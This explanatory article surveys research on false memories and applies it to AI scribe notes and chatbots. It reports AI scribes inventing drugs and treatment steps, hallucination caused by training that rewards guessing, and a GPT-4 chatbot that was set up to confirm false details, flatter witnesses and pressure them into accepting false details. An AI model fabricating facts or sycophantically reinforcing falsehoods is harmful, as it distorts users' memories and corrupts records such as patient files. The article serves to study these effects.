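# How AI fabrications affect experts' memory and confidence

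## What are false memories, and how can an AI system cause them?

A false memory is a memory of something that did not happen, or that happened differently from how the person remembers it. People form such memories without lying and usually without noticing. One well-studied cause is wrong information that a person receives after the event, for example from a leading question, a news report or another witness. AI systems have become another source of such information, because the summaries, notes and answers they write sometimes contain false statements. An AI fabrication is any false content in AI output, whether the model produced it by accident or an experimenter put it there. Domain experts often have the job of checking what an AI system wrote, and they often check it against what they remember.

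In a hypothetical case, a doctor sees a patient on Monday and prescribes a drug. An AI scribe, a program that listens to the conversation and drafts the medical note, lists a different drug. On Tuesday, after a full day of other patients, the doctor reads the note and signs it.

AI scribes have made errors of this kind in tests. In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general published the results of testing 20 scribes on simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine made up treatment steps, such as blood tests nobody had mentioned, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). These counts don't measure how often each scribe makes such errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a single scribe that also used video made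 46 errors in 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories, or about 2%. Eight of the errors were wrong drug names. In one, dutasteride with tamsulosin became solifenacin with tamsulosin. Both combinations are real treatments for urinary symptoms in men, so nothing in the note looks odd. By contrast, any reader would catch the error that cardiologists describe in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, where the heart drug nebivolol came out in a Dutch note as "patient reports no fun".

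Serious errors are uncommon in real notes. Taylor and colleagues (2026) found no significant error in 337 of 356 AI-written notes, and physicians left 143 of 960 notes unedited, many of which may have needed no change. These figures don't measure what doctors remember after reading a note with an error.

### Four outcomes for the doctor

She may have a false memory in the full sense, in which she recalls naming the wrong drug to the patient on Monday.

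She may instead believe the note about which drug she chose without remembering the choice. Psychologists call this a false belief, and separating false beliefs from false memories can change a study's results considerably. In a study by Shaw and Porter (2015), interviewers used suggestion to persuade people that they had committed a crime as teenagers, and 70% were originally counted as having formed a false memory. Other researchers recoded the same data more strictly and classified 43% of the cases as false beliefs and 26% as false memories, according to *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of fifty years of research on misinformation and memory.

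Or she remembers the right drug, sees the other one in the note, and concludes that she must be mistaken. This is called memory distrust, which is doubting one's own memory enough to rely on outside sources instead. Her memory of the visit hasn't changed, but the wrong drug still goes into the record.

Finally, she may notice the error and correct it before signing.

A doctor might sign a note that names the wrong drug because of a false memory, a false belief or self-doubt. The signature looks the same in each case, but the difference would show if a pharmacist later called with a question. A doctor with a false memory would vouch for the wrong drug. One who had only believed the note might well check, and one who had doubted herself might say she had wondered about it at the time.

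### Why the note can be wrong

The text in the note comes from a language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training data. It produces false sentences as fluently as true ones. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, points out that this way of generating text involves no intent to deceive and no awareness of error, unlike most human misinformation.

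Researchers usually call accidental fabrications hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. The model can learn things that follow a pattern, such as spelling. Other facts are arbitrary, such as a person's birthday, and a model has little basis for predicting the date if it appeared in the text only once or not at all. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

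Their mathematical argument compares two tasks: writing a valid statement, and sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Suppose that *V* is the set of plausible statements that are true and *E* the set of plausible statements that are false. The model's error rate when it writes then has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The sorting error rate is how often the model would misclassify a statement if used as a judge. The term *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones will write wrong ones, even if every sentence in its training data was true. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training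 data appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to the model after pretraining, before developers have tried to correct it.

The correction happens in the second stage, post-training, where the problem is scoring. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while one that admits ignorance has none, so developers who tune a model to these tests push it to answer even when it doesn't know. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). None of this makes fabrication unavoidable, because a model can decline to answer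 when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's summary of its own research, *Why language models hallucinate*, emphasises.

Unlike a chatbot answering a question about birthdays, an AI scribe has just processed a conversation that contains the correct drug, so its errors contradict its own input. Some errors probably begin before the note is written, when speech recognition mistakes one word for another. The doctor sees only the finished sentence. Shao suggests that its fluency and authoritative tone may make readers more inclined to trust it, but adds that researchers still have to test this.

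### What she can check it against

If the doctor has no recording of the visit, she can draw on two kinds of memory. Memory for events (episodic memory) holds what happened on a particular occasion, such as what the patient complained of on Monday and what the doctor replied. Memory for facts (semantic memory) holds general knowledge, including what each drug does and who should not take it. With her knowledge of facts, she will notice a drug that makes no sense for this patient. That knowledge helps much less when the note contains solifenacin instead of dutasteride, because she might reasonably have prescribed either. To catch that error, she needs to remember the visit itself.

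It also matters whether she has to recall a detail or recognize it. Recall means producing the detail without seeing it, as she would have to if the pharmacist asked what she had prescribed. Recognition means judging whether she has met a detail in front of her before. Reading a draft note is mostly recognition, which is harder here because the note shows the wrong drug without the right one to compare it with.

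When people remember an event, they partly reconstruct it from stored details, general knowledge and things they have learned since, rather than playing back a recording. Psychologists use the term post-event information for anything a person learns about an event afterward. Much of it is correct, and correct information can make later reports more accurate. An AI note is post-event information whether it is right or wrong, and an accurate one helps a doctor who has forgotten a dose.

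Source monitoring means judging where a remembered detail came from, such as the event itself or a later text. If solifenacin seems familiar to the doctor on Wednesday, the familiarity may come from Monday's conversation or from Tuesday's reading, and she can mistake one for the other. Such mistakes become more likely over time. As the memory of the event weakens, people become less able to notice that what they are reading differs from it. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues offer this as a reason why misinformation works better after a long delay.

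### The three-step experiment

The standard way to study this is to show participants an event, usually in a film or a series of slides, and then give some of them wrong information about it. A comparison group doesn't receive the wrong information. Everyone then takes a memory test about the original event. The misinformation effect is the drop in the accuracy of people's reports after they receive wrong information. The two early papers described next did not involve AI, and their participants were mostly university students with no special knowledge of what they saw.

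In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) first tested how the wording of a question affects people's estimates of speed. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Only the verb in the question varied, and nine students read each version. Those who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed made far less difference. Average estimates for staged crashes at 20 and 40 miles per hour all fell between 36 and 40.

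A student unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 might choose based on the verb, without any change in memory. So the second experiment tested for a detail that no one had mentioned. In it, 150 students watched a film of a four-second accident. Fifty then answered the "smashed" question, fifty the "hit" question, and fifty no question about speed. A week later, they all reported whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, against 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group without a speed question. About one person in eight reported glass without being prompted by either verb, so only the excess over that rate counts as an effect of the wording. Loftus and Palmer proposed that over time people merge what they saw with what they learned afterwards, until they cannot tell which source a detail came from.

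The second paper used plainly false information. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun knocks down a pedestrian. One slide showed the car waiting at a junction, with a stop sign for about half the students and a yield sign for the rest. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned in passing either the sign they had seen or the other one. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, they saw both versions of the slide side by side and chose the one they remembered. Of the students whose question had mentioned the correct sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong sign, which is below the 50% that guessing would produce.

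The researchers also tested whether the misled students had remembered the right sign and merely gone along with the questionnaire. They repeated the procedure with 90 people and then told them that the questionnaire might have mentioned a different sign from the one in the slides. Seventeen people had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, and only two of them (12%) now reported that they had seen one sign and read about another. To test whether the sign had entered memory at all, the researchers asked another 90 people to fill in a diagram of the scene from recall. Forty-five percent included the correct sign, so for some participants the question may have filled a gap in memory rather than displaced the original sign. Psychologists still disagree about what happens to the original memory, but the basic result has held up. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation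 effect*, replicated it online with an accident filmed in a video game. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a statistical summary of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts the average effect at about three quarters of a standard deviation, with wide variation between studies.

Two further experiments in the 1978 paper come closer to the doctor's situation. One, with 648 students, varied when the misleading question was asked. When it came straight after the slides, 46% later chose the correct sign. When it came just before the test, after a delay of between 20 minutes and a week, only 31.5% did. People are normally surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but the late question reversed this. The doctor also reads the note after a delay, the day after the visit, and decides about it immediately.

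In the other experiment the false details came in a written account, as hers do. Eighty people saw slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description of it, supposedly by someone who had had much more time to look at the slides. When the description got a detail wrong, such as a shovel leaning against a tree instead of a pair of skis, they later picked the correct slide 55.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% when it did not mention the detail. This drop is smaller than the one with the traffic signs. The researchers' explanation is that the shovel a reader imagines may look nothing like the one in the test slide, which makes the false slide easier to reject. A drug name looks the same every time the doctor reads it, so she has no such mismatch to help her reject a false one. But the participants had seen each slide for about three seconds and had no part in the accident,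 whereas the doctor chose the drug herself.

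## How does wrong information change what people report?

If a student saw a stop sign, read about a yield sign and then chose the yield sign on a test, the wrong answer alone does not show what happened to the student's memory of the stop sign. Psychologists have argued about this for more than forty years. Their experiments did not involve AI, and most tested students rather than domain experts.

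### Four explanations

The wrong information may alter the stored memory itself, so that nothing of the original stop sign remains. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) call this destructive updating in *The Fate of Memory*. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall that the idea bothered many psychologists, because textbooks taught that stored memories are permanent and that forgetting is a failure to retrieve them. Some of the support for permanence came from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients while they were awake. Pickrell, Bernstein and Loftus report in *Misinformation effect* that only 40 of his 1,100 patients produced anything like a memory, and only five reported a complete episode.

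The original memory may instead survive but become harder to retrieve. Research on forgetting had long described a similar effect with lists of word pairs. Learning a second set of answers to the same cues interferes with memory of the first set. If so, the right reminder could still help someone remember the stop sign.

The person may also remember both signs but confuse where they came from, which is called a source-monitoring error. In a model by Ayers and Reder, which Pickrell and colleagues summarise, the yield sign is more active in memory during the test because the person encountered it more recently, and the person misjudges why it is more active. This could not happen if the wrong information had completely overwritten the original, because only one sign would remain in memory.

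Finally, the person may never have stored the stop sign in memory, or may have forgotten it before the misleading question. They may then accept the yield sign as the answer, in which case the suggestion fills a gap without damaging an existing memory.

The doctor who signs a note with the wrong drug could be in any of these positions. If her memory of the right drug has become hard to retrieve, thinking back to the patient's complaint might recover it. If she has confused her sources, asking herself where she came across the name solifenacin might help. If she never stored a memory of her choice, or the note has overwritten it, she needs a recording or a copy of the prescription.

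### The objection of 1985

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard experiment cannot show whether wrong information damages people's memory or they simply accept it. If 40 of every 100 people remember the stop sign, the other 60 have to guess on a test that offers a stop sign and a yield sign, and half of them guess right. People who read nothing misleading would therefore score 70%, with 40 remembering and 30 guessing correctly.

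If reading about a yield sign harms nobody's memory, 40 of the 100 people who read about one still remember the stop sign. Of the other 60, half remember reading about a yield sign and choose it. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 of them are right. The score falls to 40 + 15 = 55%, although no one has lost a memory. The 41% score in the 1978 traffic-sign study could also arise this way if nearly everyone who had forgotten the stop sign chose the yield sign mentioned in the questionnaire.

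McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this by leaving the suggested item out of the test. Participants chose between the original item and one that had appeared in neither the slides nor the text. Someone who did not remember the stop sign and had accepted the yield sign from the text could no longer choose it, and had to guess like anyone else who did not remember. The table shows the expected scores on both tests. The last row shows the case where the misleading text erases a quarter of the memories, so 30 people in 100 remember the stop sign instead of 40.

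| | Stop sign or yield sign | Stop sign or a new sign |
|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 40 + 30 = 70% | 40 + 30 = 70% |
| Misled, no memories lost | 40 + 15 = 55% | 40 + 30 = 70% |
| Misled, a quarter of memories lost | 30 + 17.5 = 47.5% | 30 + 35 = 65% |

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with slides of a maintenance man repairing an office chair and stealing money and a calculator. In one version he had a hammer, and some people then read a text that called it a screwdriver. When the test offered a choice between the hammer and the screwdriver, 72% of people in the comparison condition chose the original item, against 37% of misled people. When a modified test replaced the screwdriver with a new item, the figures were 75% and 72%. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information neither erases the original memory nor makes it inaccessible.

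The same arithmetic shows that their explanation must involve more than forgetful people accepting a suggestion. If people either remember or guess, a score of 72% means that about 44% remembered the item and another 28% guessed correctly. Misled people should then have scored at least 44%, but they scored 37%, so some people who could remember the right item must have chosen the wrong one. McCloskey and Zaragoza allowed for this, because they thought some participants remember both versions and trust the experimenter's memory over their own. In the doctor's case, that would be memory distrust. Another possibility is that a weak memory fails only when the person sees the wrong item again on the test. Pickrell and colleagues mention this as a reason the modified test might miss real damage.

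### The replies

The last row of the table also shows that the modified test is not very sensitive. A quarter of the memories have gone, but the score drops by only five points because half of the people who forget still guess right. Loftus and colleagues raised this problem the same year. They cited an honours thesis by William Benzing, who repeated the experiment but let participants spread 100 points over four options. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and the other tools 10 each, while someone with no idea would give 25 to each. Misled participants now did worse even when the suggested tool was missing from the list. But the drop was much smaller than on the ordinary test, and Loftus and colleagues accepted that a substantial part of the usual effect may come from people who never stored the detail.

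They also argued that a test offering only two objects can miss a memory that mixes both versions. In earlier experiments, people saw a green car drive past an accident, and some were later told it was blue. Those people tended to choose blue or a bluish green when they picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 strips. They might have remembered both colours and settled on a compromise. Loftus and colleagues doubted this explanation because people defended their blended answers with strong conviction, but that conviction does not rule it out. The best evidence for blends concerns features that vary continuously, such as colour and size, so a remembered dose might shift in this way more easily than a drug name.

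Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked a separate yes-or-no question about each item instead of having people choose between two. Seventy-two Stanford students watched the office theft, which showed, for example, a Coke can on a desk. They then read an account that mentioned either a 7-Up can or just a "soft-drink" can. Finally, they answered questions about Coke, 7-Up and a third brand, Sunkist, at different points in a longer questionnaire.

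Among students who read the neutral wording, 65% recognised the original drink, compared with 43% of those who read the wrong brand. Of the misled students, 62% said they had seen the suggested brand. But both groups correctly rejected the new brand 76% of the time, which helps to explain McCloskey and Zaragoza's result. Misled students who were no longer sure they had seen a Coke still knew they had not seen a Sunkist, which is enough to pick the right answer on a two-choice test.

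One objection is that a student who remembered only the 7-Up might have rejected the Coke by assuming there was just one can. Tversky and Tuchin answer that the office was so cluttered that two cans were plausible. They also point to an experiment by Robert Belli, who asked only one question about each item and still found that misled people had much worse memory for the original. Some students clearly remembered both drinks, since 19% of the misled said yes to both the original and the suggested brand.

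Checking a draft note is more like this test than like a choice between two pictures, because the doctor sees one drug name and has to accept or reject it. Her confidence may be a poor guide to whether she is right. On a five-point scale, misled students' confidence averaged 3.6 when they wrongly accepted the suggested brand and 3.0 when they correctly rejected it.

More recent work supports a mixture of causes. Wiechert and colleagues followed their online replication of the traffic-sign study with a version in which people bet points on four options according to their confidence. The misinformation effect shrank but remained, so going along with the suggestion explains only part of it. The effect disappeared in a further experiment, where participants encountered the misleading version before the original event. Wiechert and colleagues think this favours explanations in which later information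 overwrites or blocks the earlier memory, but caution that the order itself could be responsible. Ayers and Reder's model would also predict an advantage for whichever sign came last.

Pickrell and colleagues describe a consensus that no single process produces all misinformation effects. Loftus and colleagues conceded that researchers may never rule out the possibility that the original memory is intact but can't be retrieved. The size of a misinformation effect therefore measures wrong reports, only some of which come from a changed memory.

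### Noticing the conflict

People are more likely to reject a suggestion if they notice that it conflicts with what they remember, which psychologists call the discrepancy detection principle. In 1986 Tousignant, Hall and Loftus found that people who took longer to read a misleading account accepted fewer of its false details. The slower readers probably noticed more of the conflicts, although they may also have differed in other ways. Noticing a conflict may even strengthen the original memory, perhaps because the person thinks back to the correct detail. Washington University in St. Louis' *Misinformation may improve event recall, study finds* describes research in which wrong information sometimes improved later recall of the event.

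People can notice that information conflicts with an event only if they have a usable memory of the event when they read the information. *Self-delivered misinformation* links this principle to timing in the traffic-sign experiments, where the misleading question did the most harm when it came long after the event and just before the test.

Plausibility matters because readers are less likely to notice a small discrepancy. Pickrell and colleagues list subtle discrepancies among the conditions that strengthen the misinformation effect. People are also more easily misled about peripheral details than central ones. Which details are central depends on the person and the task. The drug is central to a prescription, but it may be one detail among many in a long visit about several complaints.

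Repeating wrong information seems to make people more likely to accept it, even though each exposure is another chance to spot the error. In an experiment that Loftus and colleagues describe in their 2025 history of the field, people watched a film of a burglary and a car chase, and those who encountered a false detail three times accepted it more often than those who encountered it once. Repetition in different forms, such as speech and writing, had a stronger effect than repetition in one form. The number of people who repeat a claim may matter less. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* reports that repeating misinformation lowered accuracy, while attributing it to three witnesses instead of one made no difference. Overall, participants recognised 51% of the details they had been misled about and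 69% of the others. If the same holds for medical records, a wrong drug copied from a note into a referral letter and a discharge summary could become more convincing to a doctor who reads all three.

For decades, researchers believed that people resist blatant errors. Their evidence was a 1979 experiment by Loftus, in which people saw slides of a wallet theft and then read an account of it. Those who read one blatantly false detail did not accept it, and they also accepted fewer of the subtle false details in the same account, perhaps because the obvious error had put them on guard.

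O'Donnell (2025) tested both findings with Jason Chan in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*. Their first experiment repeated the original design, comparing people who read four subtle false details with people who read the same four plus a blatant one. The second used a video and also varied whether people took a memory test before reading the account. Neither experiment reproduced the resistance to the blatant error or the protection against the subtle ones. The researchers then analysed the data in many other ways, and most of these analyses showed no significant benefit from the blatant error.

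In *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, a commentary on the replication, Loftus (2025) accepts that even blatant misinformation can influence people and adds that it can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. The results do not overturn discrepancy detection, because participants may miss an error that looks blatant to an experimenter. But they remove a reason for thinking that one obvious mistake protects readers from the others. A doctor who notices the error in "patient reports no fun" may be no more likely to catch the solifenacin error three lines below. Researchers used to compare discovering a blatant error to receiving an explicit warning, but the evidence for warnings is more favourable.

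### Events that never happened

All of these experiments changed details of something people had really seen. Other researchers, also without AI, have tried to make people remember whole events that never happened, where there is no original memory to alter or block. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes Hyman and Kleinknecht's theory that people form such a memory only if they accept the event as plausible, build an image or story of it, and then mistake that image or story for a memory of their own experience.

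In the best-known study, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) asked relatives of 24 participants for three true childhood stories and added a false one. In the false story the participant, aged about five, got lost in a shopping mall and cried until an elderly woman came to help. The researchers included details specific to each family, such as where they usually shopped, and checked with the relative that the event had not happened. Participants wrote down what they remembered of all four events and then gave two interviews over the following weeks. About 25% reported a full or partial memory of getting lost, and participants recalled 68% of the true events.

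Later studies used other events. Hyman and colleagues suggested false events to 51 students, such as having spilled a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody remembered the false event in the first interview, but about 18% did in the second and 25% in the third. Pezdek and colleagues tested only 20 participants. 15% accepted a story about getting lost in a mall and none accepted one about a childhood enema, so plausibility seems to matter here too.

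Written suggestions can prompt false memory reports at least as well as pictures. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) describes an experiment with 44 young adults in which 82% of those who read a false story about a childhood balloon ride reported at least a vague image or memory of it, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photograph.

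Brewin and Andrews reviewed this research because they thought others had overstated how easily people form such memories. They separated the belief that an event happened, the experience of recollecting it, and confidence that the recollection is accurate. They counted a memory as full only if it had both the experience and the confidence. Across the studies that tried to implant a memory of an event with apparent support from relatives or photographs, an average of 47% of participants had some experience of recollecting the event, but only 15% were likely to have a full memory. Asking people only to imagine an event, or giving them false feedback that it had probably happened, usually raised their belief slightly and left them thinking the event unlikely.

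People use the word "remember" loosely, so it can describe a belief as well as a recollection. In a Dutch study that Brewin and Andrews cite, two thirds of participants seemed to remember footage of the assassination of the politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such footage exists. More detailed questions showed that 80% of these statements expressed a belief that the footage existed rather than a recollection of seeing it.

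Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) replied in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that the rate is higher. They cited a reanalysis that pooled eight studies and coded every participant's account by the same rules. It found complete or substantial false memories in 22% of people and partial ones in another 9%. They also pointed out that a drug that harmed 15% of its users would not stay on the market. They rejected 15% as an upper limit because the experiments consisted of a few short interviews with little pressure, some included conditions designed to produce few false memories, and the memories became richer and more common with each interview. Weeks of suggestion from a trusted therapist might therefore produce more.

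The estimates of 15% and 22% are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, and most of the gap could come from how each side defines a full memory. Brewin and Andrews were right that many reported "memories" are uncertain images or beliefs, and Nash and colleagues were right that a rate depends on the procedure and is not a fixed share of people who are susceptible. Their forecast for longer and stronger suggestion is reasonable given the rise between interviews, but it goes beyond what the experiments tested.

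In 2023 Gillian Murphy and colleagues reopened the dispute by repeating the mall study with a larger sample of 123 people, excluding psychology students. Trained coders classified 35% of participants as having a false memory (27% partial and 8% full). But only 14% of the participants themselves said they remembered getting lost, while another 52% believed it had happened without remembering it.

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin then reread the accounts of the 43 people the coders had counted as having a false memory, looking for six core details of the false story. On average, the 43 recalled about one and a half of these details. Of those with supposedly full memories, 20% did not explicitly recall being lost. About half of the 43 described other experiences that may have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate of false memories might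 be as low as 4%.

Critics challenged both parts of this argument in replies that Drouin and colleagues summarise. Murphy and Greene objected that counting details gives the name of the mall the same weight as being lost. One of the six details was the child's age, which nobody with a full false memory had mentioned. Loftus and others added that people often build false memories from pieces of real experience, and that accurate memories of real events also contain errors and gaps.

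Some participants in the mall study may have been remembering a real event, because many children do get lost and parents may forget it or never know. This is a serious problem for that study but a weaker objection to studies that use unusual events. In a recent Norwegian experiment with doctored photographs of a ride on a Viking ship, 8 of 20 students reported a clear or partial memory of the ride by the third interview. There is therefore good evidence that false memories can be implanted, but how often this happens remains uncertain.

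We can't apply these rates to an AI note with an invented blood test. The blood test is a small addition to a real visit, which may make it easier to accept, but no relative vouches for it, and nobody interviews the doctor three times to help her remember it. The replication suggests how such a memory might look to someone else. About 1,000 mock jurors read participants' accounts of the false event and judged 39% of them to be real memories, though the participants themselves had been much less sure.

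## What have experiments with chatbots, images and AI summaries found?

Since 2024, researchers have rerun the three-step experiment with an AI system supplying the wrong information. In some versions a chatbot asks misleading questions, while in others people look at pictures altered by AI or read a summary written by a language model. Almost all the evidence below comes from laypeople, and none of the studies chose participants for their knowledge of a field. Most of the researchers planted the AI fabrications themselves so that everyone in a group would see the same error.

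### Interviews with a chatbot

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained a false assumption. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The remaining 50, the control group, answered no questions at this stage.

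Fifty people answered the questions on an online form. Another 50 answered the same questions from a "police chatbot" that followed a fixed script. The last 50 had a chatbot that also used the language model GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to treat the false answer to each misleading question as correct. When a participant agreed that there had been a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot said this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and complimented the participant on noticing the camera.

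A few minutes later, everyone answered 25 follow-up questions on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Any answer on the "yes" side about one of the five false details counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 answered the same questions again. The table shows the share of the five false details that each group reported.

| | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
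| Control group | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of answers, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of users. People who talked to the generative chatbot reported an average of 1.82 of the five false details. The control group, which got no misleading questions, reported 0.54, so the generative chatbot raised the rate by about 26 percentage points and the online form by about 11. Some of the "yes" answers may have been guesses or false beliefs rather than memories, since the scale didn't measure whether people could picture the detail.

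The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so there is little sign that a chat window is in itself more misleading. The clear increase came with the comments, which repeated, embellished and confirmed the false detail. The experiment can't show which of the three mattered most. The comments also put pressure on people who resisted. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but when one participant wrote that they weren't sure any did, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. That could be a false memory, but it could also be memory distrust, because someone who is told that the records contradict them has a reason to give in.

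Chan and colleagues connect their result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. An ordinary chatbot might well agree with a witness who is already mistaken, but it would not normally have a list of false details to defend. The 36.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of the risk a witness takes by talking to an ordinary chatbot.

The study also had no human interviewer who gave the same feedback. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which confirming feedback in witness interviews increased both false memories and confidence in them, so a police officer reading out GPT-4's comments might have done as much harm. They also cite an experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a recognition test. The robot influenced them about as much as humans did, and 77% of the wrong words it supplied appeared as errors. This experiment compared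 a machine with people, but it tested memory for words, and the robot did not conduct an interview.

Chan and colleagues stress that the generative chatbot's false memories were still present after a week, but the other groups had partly caught up by then. The generative chatbot's lead over the control group shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 points, and its lead over the online form from 14.8 to 7.6. Chan and colleagues think people in these groups increasingly confused the video with later suggestions or with things they had imagined. The first test may have contributed, because it asked everyone, including the control group, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. Everyone had therefore been asked a misleading question before the second test.

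### Reading or seeing a false version

An AI scribe gives the doctor a text to read, so an experiment with written summaries is a closer match than one with interviews. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) reused the stop and yield signs from the 1978 experiments. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched a 25-second animated clip in which a red car approaches a junction with one of the two signs, turns and hits a pedestrian. They returned after 24 to 48 hours, read a summary of the clip and answered 12 questions with two options each.

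The analysis covered 328 people. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the other sign. As in 1978, misled people did worse than chance. When asked whether the clip showed day or night, 96.6% answered correctly, so people had not forgotten the clip in general. The 39-point gap is close to the 34-point gap that Loftus, Miller and Burns found with a misleading question, although the event, the delay and the form of the misinformation differed.

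This does not show what happened to the participants' memories of the sign. In the test, they chose between the original sign and the suggested one, so McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies here too.

People can also follow a misleading AI system without any change in memory. Møller and Pierri (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked about 900 people questions about videos. Some had only the videos, some also had an AI assistant, and some had the videos and an assistant designed to give false answers. The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by up to 32%, even though its users could look at the video. At least some participants in the traffic-sign study, who did not have the evidence in front of them, may also have accepted false information without any change in memory.

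A false picture might mislead people more than false text, because it supplies the visual detail that a reader has to imagine. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 Americans aged 20 to 73. Participants had two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including images of a wedding, politicians and a running race. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set, supposedly the same pictures with a filter applied.

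A quarter of the participants saw a second set identical to the first. Another quarter saw a set in which the researchers had used Adobe Photoshop's AI tools to alter 12 of the photographs. For example, they changed a woman's expression, added a military vehicle and removed signs of melting ice. The third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original photographs, and the fourth saw five-second AI videos made from the edited set. All participants then answered questions about the first set, with the critical part of each picture masked. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure.

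The group that saw the original photographs twice gave an average of 2.3 false answers about the 12 that the researchers had chosen for editing. The average was 2.8 after videos of the originals, 3.8 after edited photographs and 4.6 after videos of edited photographs. The groups did not differ on the 12 unedited photographs, so the edits seem to have distorted only what people reported about the edited pictures. Even the group that saw videos of edited photographs gave slightly more correct answers (5.3) than false ones.

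Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that turning an edited picture into a video amplifies the effect. The averages are consistent with this, but the researchers list no significant difference in the number of false answers between edited photographs and videos made from them. The effect may also depend on what was edited. After edited photographs, false answers about people rose from 19% in the control group to 42%, and false answers about surroundings rose from 10% to 25%. False answers about objects rose less, from 16% to 21%. The researchers present these breakdowns only as descriptive, and each is based on a few photographs.

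*研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of a Washington Post report, notes that deepfake videos do not reliably create more false memories than plain text. It also mentions an experiment in which nearly half the participants remembered nonexistent film remakes, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith. In another experiment, people worked out ideas with and without an AI system, and a week later they struggled to tell which ideas had been their own. This is a failure of source monitoring, which can happen even when people have not been given false information.

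The traffic-sign and photograph experiments share a weakness, which is that their comparison groups received the correct detail a second time. The accurate summary named the right sign, and the control group in the photograph study saw the original pictures again. The reported differences therefore combine the benefit of a reminder with the harm from the false version. Separating the two would require another group with no second exposure. The differences still measure how much it matters whether a note is right or wrong, but they overstate the harm of a wrong note compared with no note.

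### Is a conversation worse than a summary?

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) directly compared chatbots with summaries. After 180 people read factual material, the researchers divided them into five groups. One group did nothing more, one read an honest summary, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the material with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. An anonymous online account of the study lists the topics as a British shoplifting case, the funding of drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. These participants were remembering something they had read, whereas those in the other experiments had seen an event or a photograph.

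The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the other conditions. The paper's abstract reports that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the increase was too small to rule out chance.

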